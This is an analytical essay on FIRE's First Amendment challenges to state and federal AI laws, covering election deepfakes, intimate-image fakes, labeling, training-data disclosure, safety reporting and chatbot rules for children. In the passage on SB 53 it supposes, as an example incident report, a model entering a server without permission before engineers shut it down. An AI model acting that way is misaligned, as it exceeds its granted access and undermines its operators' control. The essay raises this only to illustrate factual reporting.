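A defender could answer that the ad does contain a falsehood, because a synthetic actor can deliver an old post with a sneer and viewers may think the candidate said it last week. That is a good reason to tell viewers the footage is fake but a poor reason to remove it, since removal also takes away an accurate quotation that voters may want to know about. AB 2655 required removal during the months when the quotation matters most.

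FIRE also objects to the 120-day period. Courts more readily accept limits on speech just before an election, when a candidate has no time to reply. FIRE relies on *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016), which struck down an Ohio law on false campaign statements. The brief attributes that decision to the Supreme Court, but it came from the Sixth Circuit, so it does not bind the Ninth. The objection is still sound, because in 2026 the periods before California's June primary and November election would together have covered about eight months.

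The brief's other hypothetical examples, in which platforms have to remove private messages or a neighbor's post about a property line, are weaker. AB 2655 required removal only if the content was a realistic fake, someone had reported it, and the platform knew it was hosting such a fake or recklessly disregarded that fact.

The larger danger is that platforms would remove lawful posts to be safe. Users upload about 12,000 hours of video to Rumble every day, and Alliance Defending Freedom counts at least 866 candidates in California's 2026 elections. Rumble's reviewers would need to know what each candidate had and had not said. A legislative committee warned about this before the bill passed.

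Finally, FIRE says that California had less restrictive means, above all counterspeech. EPIC's reply in defense of AB 2839 is the most serious challenge to FIRE's case. Anyone could have checked the false claim in *Alvarez* against a list of medal winners, but no list records everything a candidate has ever said, and a viewer who looks for corroboration may find another fake. EPIC also argues that recommendation algorithms may keep the correction from the people who saw the original.

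FIRE answers that if the internet spreads lies faster, it must spread corrections equally fast, but this does not follow. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, in *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018), tracked about 126,000 stories on Twitter and found that false ones traveled farther and faster than true ones. The challengers' expert had better evidence in Community Notes, which lets X users attach corrections to posts. These corrections at least appear on the false post itself, although they can arrive after most people have seen it.

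### What deepfakes do to voters

Much of this depends on whether election deepfakes change what people believe or how they vote. FIRE and TechFreedom argue that these deepfakes have had little effect, citing mainly work from 2023 and 2024. The best known is a review of 78 election deepfakes by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They found that half involved no intent to deceive, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Their review covers only the 2024 elections. It classified the deepfakes without measuring what voters believed, so it cannot show that the deceptive ones failed.

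Experiments give better evidence of whether people believe deepfakes. For their 2025 paper *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger presented more than 5,000 Americans with invented political scandals as video, audio or text. Nearly half of those who saw a deepfake video believed the scandal, but a similar share believed the text and audio versions.

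Each side can use that result. If text deceives as many people as video does, a law that restricts only video is harder to justify. But FIRE's confidence that voters can sort truth from falsehood looks optimistic when nearly half of them fail. The fakes in this experiment also predate current video generators, so the comparison with text may be different now.

Clark and Lewandowsky tested whether warnings stop deepfakes from influencing viewers in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026). In three experiments, each with fewer than 300 people, participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, even when they had received a specific warning that the video was fake and believed it.

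If that holds for campaign videos, labels and counterspeech would both be less effective, because labels and most counterspeech are warnings. Removal would then seem more necessary, but also more dangerous if the platform has misjudged the video. The experiments were small and concerned strangers, so the effect may be weaker for a candidate about whom voters already have an opinion.

The only 2026 study cited in FIRE's brief found that "inoculation," or preparing people in advance, helps them spot political deepfakes. This supports FIRE's suggestion that states fund media literacy, but not the brief's claim that rebuttal after the fact is already working.

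None of these experiments measured votes. Most partisans will not change sides over one video, and a false belief about a candidate does not necessarily change how anyone votes. FIRE is therefore right that nobody has shown a deepfake deciding an American election. But this would be hard to prove, because no one can rerun an election without the fake. A court that required such proof would in effect rule out these laws altogether. Mendez struck down AB 2839 without requiring it.

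### Minnesota, Hawaii and FIRE's wider campaign

Minnesota makes it a crime to spread a realistic deepfake near an election without the depicted person's consent and with intent to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, sued in September 2024. The district court denied them a preliminary injunction, and the Eighth Circuit also ruled against them in *Kohls v. Ellison* in February 2026. Neither court decided whether the law is constitutional. Kohls lacked standing, meaning a real or threatened injury, because the law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe and he labels his videos as parody. Franson had waited too long to claim an emergency, since she sued about 16 months after the law passed.

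Kohls could sue over California's law because the state had told Mendez that a voter might have taken his Harris video for real, which meant he faced a threat of enforcement. In Minnesota, he could not sue because the video was obviously a joke. That outcome protects Kohls in practice but leaves Minnesota's law in force against people who do not label their work.

X Corp. brought a separate challenge, *X Corp. v. Ellison*, in April 2025, which includes a claim under Section 230. FIRE is not a party to either Minnesota case, but its Ninth Circuit brief relies heavily on *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), in which the Eighth Circuit struck down another Minnesota law, which restricted false statements about ballot questions. That decision binds federal judges in Minnesota, so it would make the deepfake law harder to defend if a challenger with standing got a ruling on the merits.

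Jeff Hancock, a Stanford expert on misinformation, submitted a declaration on the dangers of deepfakes in support of Minnesota's law. The judge excluded it because it cited articles that an AI model had invented.

Hawaii's law prohibited recklessly distributing deceptive media in disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or "changing the voting behavior of voters," which is the purpose of nearly all campaign speech. On January 30, 2026, in another suit by The Babylon Bee, Judge Shanlyn Park ruled on the merits that the law was unconstitutional, as reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026).

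FIRE has objected to other states' laws before they reach court. In February 2026, John Coleman argued in the New York Post that Governor Kathy Hochul's plan to restrict AI-generated political speech would fail under the First Amendment. FIRE has also campaigned against election deepfake measures in Virginia and Texas.

At the federal level, FIRE filed comments with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which was considering a petition for a rule on deepfakes in campaign ads, and with the FCC, which had proposed disclosures for AI in political ads on radio and television. The FEC declined to write a new rule in September 2024, saying that the existing ban on fraudulently speaking for another candidate applies whatever technology the speaker uses. That is close to FIRE's general position, but the ban is narrow. It covers a campaign that pretends to speak for its opponent but not an ordinary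 supporter who posts a fake.

### Deepfakes outside elections

FIRE's arguments about protecting democratic debate have less force when a deepfake shows a private person naked. The image contributes nothing to public discussion, and it harms the victim even if nobody believes it is real. An "AI-generated" label or counterspeech therefore would not help, for example, a teenager whose classmates are passing around a fake nude of them.

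The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Because Congress passed it, challengers cannot use the Section 230 argument that defeated AB 2655.

The highest courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent, which supports the privacy argument for such a law. Those rulings do not settle the matter for deepfakes, because a fake discloses no true secret. But a fake does take away the same control over who sees a person's body.

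FIRE objects mainly to the removal duty. A platform has two days to decide, faces federal enforcement if it wrongly leaves an image up, and risks little if it wrongly takes one down. FIRE expects false requests against news, satire and lawful adult material, and says the law lacks adequate safeguards against them. President Trump made that fear more credible when he told Congress in March 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too." The objection is a reason to penalize false requests and let the person who posted the image contest its removal, but a much weaker reason to leave victims with only a lawsuit, since copies spread while the suit proceeds.

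The NO FAKES Act, which senators reintroduced in April 2025, would protect voices and likenesses more generally by creating a federal right to control realistic digital replicas of oneself. Heirs could hold that right for decades after a death. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, passed in 2024, added voices to the state's existing protection for names and likenesses. Supporters say that singers should decide whether AI imitates their voices, particularly if the copies compete for the same listeners. The Supreme Court accepted a related argument in *Zacchini* (1977), when it let a human cannonball sue a television station for broadcasting his entire act without permission.

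FIRE replies that people have always depicted others without asking, in biographies, impressions and political cartoons, and that people can use a right to refuse consent to suppress criticism. The NO FAKES bill has exceptions for news, documentary, parody and satire. FIRE considers them inadequate because a small filmmaker who receives a legal threat may give up before a judge can apply them. The bill could cover both a fake song sold as a substitute for the real singer, where the consent argument is strongest, and a film about a dead president, where it is weakest.

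The ELVIS Act also lets people sue the maker of a tool whose primary purpose is to produce unauthorized copies of someone's voice or likeness. This conflicts with FIRE's principle that liability belongs to the person who misuses a tool. But the "primary purpose" limit should exclude general image and voice generators, so the provision is much narrower than a requirement that every developer prevent misuse.

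## Whether states may require labels, disclosures and safeguards

Many state AI bills require companies to label what their models produce, publish reports or check users' ages, rather than banning speech. FIRE's John Coleman argued before a Kentucky legislative committee on January 12, 2026 that rules like these carry "substantial constitutional risk." *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Speech* (Coleman, 2026) lists four kinds of such rules.

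Some rules limit who may use an AI system or which lawful answers a general-purpose chatbot may give. These rules bind the developer, but they also burden the user's right to receive information. Others forbid people or businesses from using AI to make or distribute protected expression, which burdens the right to share it. Identity checks make users identify themselves before they ask a chatbot anything. Coleman opposes these checks by citing *McIntyre* (1995), in which the Supreme Court protected an Ohio woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets about a school tax. Coleman calls state-mandated labels, watermarks or warnings on AI-made material compelled speech and cites *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), which let a New Hampshire couple cover the motto "Live Free or Die" on their license plates.

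He asked Kentucky only for targeted revisions to two sections of SB 4, the state's 2025 AI law, that require disclosures and assessments for expressive uses of AI. He also predicted that courts would treat AI rules much as they have treated similar rules for social media.

### Labels as compelled speech

FIRE considers a required label compelled speech even if the label is true and invisible. Its main example is Washington's HB 1170, a bill requiring AI providers to put a hidden, machine-readable mark in images, video and audio and to offer a tool that detects it. FIRE testified against the bill, arguing that speakers have a right to control their own expression and that the bill addressed no particular problem.

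The appeal to conscience is weak here. Unlike a state motto, a hidden mark that means "made with AI" doesn't require anyone to profess a belief, and it wouldn't ruin a parody as AB 2839's satire label could. But the Supreme Court held in *Riley* (1988) that compelling people to state facts also burdens speech, and it struck down a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors how much of their money reached charity. FIRE is therefore right that the label is compelled speech, but whether a state may require it depends on how strictly a court would review it.

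FIRE also expects labels to backfire. Honest users would comply and look deceptive, while forgers would use foreign or unmarked tools, and viewers might then trust a fake because it had no mark. This is a serious problem for any labeling law. But FIRE weakens its point by complaining in the same article that nobody can reliably detect AI-made media, since hidden marks are an attempt to make such media detectable.

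*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts apply to compelled disclosures. Strict scrutiny is the default. For commercial speech, courts usually apply the *Central Hudson* test, which requires a substantial state interest and a rule that directly advances it without going further than necessary. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees to disclose that they might owe court costs. Under *Zauderer*, a disclosure must be purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial state interest, and not unduly burdensome.

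Courts have applied *Zauderer* well beyond misleading advertisements, for example to warnings about sugar and cigarettes. They have been less willing to do so since 2018, when the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centers, because abortion is controversial. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, later allowed a notice about cell phone radiation, but courts have blocked cancer warnings about glyphosate and acrylamide because scientists disagree about the risk.

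*Zauderer* fits reasonably well when a company must tell customers they are talking to software, because the company is describing its own product. FIRE is right that it fits badly when the state requires a label on somebody's cartoon, because the cartoon is not an advertisement and the artist may be selling nothing. HB 1170 is harder to classify because it regulates the company that sells the image generator, but the mark it requires stays with the user's picture. If a state let users remove the mark, people who wanted to deceive could remove it too.

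### Training data and *xAI v. Bonta*

The leading test of these rules for AI concerns California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026. It requires developers to post a summary of the data used to train any generative AI system they offer to Californians. The summary must cover where the data came from, roughly how much there was, and whether it included copyrighted works or personal information. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech and that California hoped to influence Grok's views by exposing its sources.

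Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. In his order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. For instance, someone who wants medical answers may want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. Bernal found nothing in the statute aimed at Grok's opinions. The language about bias that xAI quoted came from a labor federation that supported the bill.

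Bernal, however, applied *Central Hudson* instead of the lenient *Zauderer* test, noting that the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win under *Central Hudson* if it could show that the summaries hardly help consumers or that California demanded more than it needed.

On appeal, xAI wants strict scrutiny and California wants the most deferential review available. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling for xAI would endanger nearly every disclosure law, including those on AI safety. The Ninth Circuit had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

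The case has also exposed a division among free-speech groups. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed a brief supporting California in July. Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) calls for relaxed review of laws that promote accurate information about commercial products, because large companies otherwise control what anyone knows about their AI systems. FIRE was much more wary of required disclosure in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the case about social media moderation reports. FIRE's *X Corp. v. Bonta* says that moderation policies resemble a newspaper's editorial decisions more than they resemble advertising.

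FIRE's own emphasis on the listener supports Knight's position, because a summary of training data gives readers more information without limiting what Grok may tell them. The summary is also much more matter-of-fact than the reports in *X Corp.*, in which platforms had to address categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

A Ninth Circuit ruling on climate disclosures has since improved California's position. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided on November 9, a divided panel found that California could probably make large companies report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the panel treated those figures as commercial speech because they are factual and matter to investors. The panel applied strict scrutiny to reports on suppliers' and customers' emissions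 and on climate-related financial risk, and found both requirements probably unconstitutional. It did not decide how far *Zauderer* reaches.

Disclosing training data looks more like disclosing a company's own emissions. xAI could answer that other people produced most of the data, but it selected the data and should know where it came from.

### Safety tests and incident reports

*Sanchez* matters even more for California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and report serious safety incidents to the state. FIRE's objection to the risk reports required by a Texas bill concerned reports on a model's "expressive output" and on AI as a tool for expression, so it does not cover a good deal of safety work.

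A state that orders a developer to test whether its model can break into a power company's network is regulating conduct, not speech, although a ban on releasing models that give certain answers would raise FIRE's objection again. Publishing the result is speech, but an incident report can be as factual as an emissions figure. For example, it might record that a model entered a server without permission on a certain date and that engineers shut it down.

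Required forecasts are more vulnerable. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the *Sanchez* panel objected to climate-risk reports because they required companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to make value judgments in a framework the state had chosen. Estimating the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe also involves prediction and judgment. But SB 53 has developers write their own frameworks, and the *X Corp.* court suggested that a state may require a company to publish policies it already has. A law that made developers rate their chatbots for "harmful" opinions would be much closer to what FIRE fears.

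### Texas, Colorado and SB 1047

FIRE has objected most strongly to bills that make developers liable for "algorithmic discrimination." The original Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) would have required reasonable care to prevent such discrimination, created a state AI council and mandated regular risk reports. FIRE expected the bill to chill AI models much as broad anti-discrimination rules had chilled speech on campus.

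FIRE's account of the reasonable-care standard is misleading. *AI is new — the laws that govern it don’t have to be* says the standard would create liability if there was "a greater than 50% chance" that the developer could reasonably have prevented discrimination. That figure describes how sure a civil court must be of the facts in nearly any lawsuit, not how careful a developer must be. The article's example of useful AI at risk, cancer screening, also has little to do with free speech.

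TRAIGA's sponsor replaced it in March 2025 with HB 149, which at first barred companies from building AI that intentionally discriminated by political viewpoint. FIRE objected that *Moody* had cast serious doubt on similar rules for social media. This was a better objection than the one about cancer screening because it concerned what a model may say. The final law, which took effect in January 2026, dropped the viewpoint clause. It punishes discrimination only where there is some intent to discriminate. Inserra (2026) acknowledges this in *xAI Sues Over Yet Another Colorado Law That Threatens Free Expression* but still criticizes the law as vague.

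Colorado had gone further in 2024 with SB 24-205, which imposed a duty of care on companies that built or used "high-risk" AI for decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, alleging that the law would make Grok promote the state's views on racial justice. xAI's best evidence was the law's exemption for treating people differently to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." Inserra, of the Cato Institute, calls that viewpoint discrimination. He quotes Lukianoff, who said of the lawsuit that AI tools are "the new libraries" and that society is in trouble if the law rewards them for saying "what will not get them sued."

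Lukianoff's comparison suits a chatbot that answers a question about slavery but not software that rejects a mortgage application, and Colorado's law was mostly about software of the latter kind. The National Association of Attorneys General described the law as covering AI that makes decisions and leaving out tools like ChatGPT, according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026). A lender cannot escape discrimination law by putting its refusal into words, and FIRE itself says that existing discrimination law applies to AI. The diversity exemption raises a question of equal treatment more than one of free speech, and xAI also raised equal treatment in court.

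But the two uses can overlap. If an employer asks Grok to rank résumés, a general chatbot becomes part of a hiring decision, and a developer who fears liability may retrain the model for everyone, including students who use it for history homework. Colorado could have avoided much of that risk by placing the duty on the employer, which would also match FIRE's view of who should be liable.

The courts never tested SB 24-205. The US Justice Department joined xAI's side, and Colorado agreed not to enforce the law until the court had ruled on a request to block it. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026)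 notes that the new law removes the duty of care. Companies must instead tell people when AI plays a material part in decisions about matters such as jobs, health care and housing. This requirement looks much harder to challenge under the First Amendment because the notice states a plain fact to someone in the middle of a transaction.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, dealt with catastrophic harms from the largest models. FIRE cites the veto as one sign that states were slowing down, and quotes Newsom's remark that regulating a young technology requires adaptability. In the article, FIRE makes no separate First Amendment argument against SB 1047 and says that it "does not endorse any particular course of action." It writes more favorably about a Utah statute that prevents companies from escaping liability by blaming their AI.

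### Chatbots and children

Laws on companion chatbots combine the kinds of rules that worry FIRE. In *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026), FIRE objects to warnings on every chatbot, to age checks and to proposals to forbid training a chatbot to give "emotional support."

The case for such laws starts with deaths like the one in *Garcia*. A companion chatbot can simulate a devoted friend at any hour, and a child may take that friendship seriously. Parents rarely see the conversation. The company can detect that a user is writing about suicide and change how the system responds, whereas a lawsuit under existing law usually comes after the harm. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, therefore requires companion chatbot operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users they know are minors, every three hours, that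 they are talking to AI and should take a break.

FIRE's complaint about blanket warnings is weaker against a rule that targets a particular danger in this way. Its objection to banning "emotional support" is much stronger. The phrase could cover a kind reply to a teenager whose grandmother has died, and a developer worried about penalties might make its chatbot refuse to discuss grief at all.

Age checks are the hardest issue because they burden adults too. Coleman argues against them in *Overzealous AI regulation is a danger to free speech* (The Blaze, 2026), which criticizes the GUARD Act, a federal bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee had just approved. The bill would require everyone to have an account and prove their age, make companies freeze existing accounts until they verified the user, and impose penalties of up to $100,000 per violation. Coleman asks whether a woman in an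 abusive relationship would still seek advice from a chatbot if she first had to identify herself.

The Supreme Court made age checks easier to defend in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), when it upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornography sites. But that law restricted material that a state may keep from children. Most of what a general chatbot writes is speech that children may receive, so *Paxton* gives more support to age checks for a sexual role-play service than for a homework helper.

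Coleman also objects that the GUARD Act would penalize chatbots that "encourage" or "promote" certain protected speech. He does not say which speech, but the bill's list, as introduced in October 2025, included suicide, self-injury and sexual or imminent physical violence. A constitutional question remains, because a novelist may lawfully write sympathetically about suicide, but the list makes the bill look far less like a plan to control opinion.

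### Federal preemption

Congress could also stop states from regulating AI at all. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed withholding federal money from states that enforced AI laws during a ten-year moratorium, but 99 senators voted to remove the proposal from a budget bill, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI*. Republicans then failed to add a similar measure to the annual defense bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs" or require disclosures that violate the First Amendment, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026).

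FIRE's Ari Cohn discussed the moratorium's failure in *Tech check*, on the group's podcast. Coleman's article on the GUARD Act gives a standard for judging later proposals: "consistency isn't the same as constitutionality." A national law that copied the states' speech restrictions would only extend them nationwide. By the same reasoning, preemption is a poor substitute for First Amendment review, because it can remove a valid notice requirement for hiring software along with an invalid ban on parody. Opponents of preemption also dispute FIRE's starting point. *CHT's Response to President Trump's Executive Order on State AI Preemption*, from the Center for Humane Technology, says that victims of AI-enabled fraud already struggle to find legal recourse.

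### Whether AI will follow social media

Coleman bases the forecast on cases in which courts blocked state social media laws, including an Arkansas age-check law and an Ohio law on access and disclosure. The ruling on California's election deepfake law fits the forecast, and so does *X Corp.* for laws that require reports on controversial content. More recent Ninth Circuit decisions fit it less well.

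In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit refused to block most of California's SB 976, which restricts "addictive" feeds for minors. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, had brought a facial challenge. The court said that *Moody* required NetChoice to show how each company's feed worked and why it was expressive, which may often be "nearly impossible". EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025) adds that the judges blocked a rule letting parents hide like counts, because it was content-based. The court put off ruling on age checks, which were not due to begin until 2027.

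A second setback came on March 12, 2026, in NetChoice's challenge to California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, which regulates online services that children are likely to use. FIRE lawyers had represented NetChoice in the case. NetChoice had won in 2024, when the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement that companies report on risks to children. This time the court lifted much of a broader injunction, again because NetChoice had not built the record that a facial challenge needs. EPIC, which had filed briefs against NetChoice, welcomed the decision in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026). The court still kept the block on rules that used vague terms such as the "best interest of children," which is a warning to states that want to ban "emotional support."

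These rulings make it harder to strike down a whole law before anyone has shown how it affects particular services, though they do not establish that age checks or design rules are constitutional. That difficulty is a bigger obstacle for AI companies than Coleman's testimony suggests, because one chatbot may write poems, screen job applicants and give medical advice, and a law may burden protected speech in only some of those uses. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that Bernal found too many "generalizations and hypotheticals" even in xAI's narrower challenge to AB 2013, which concerned the company's own models.
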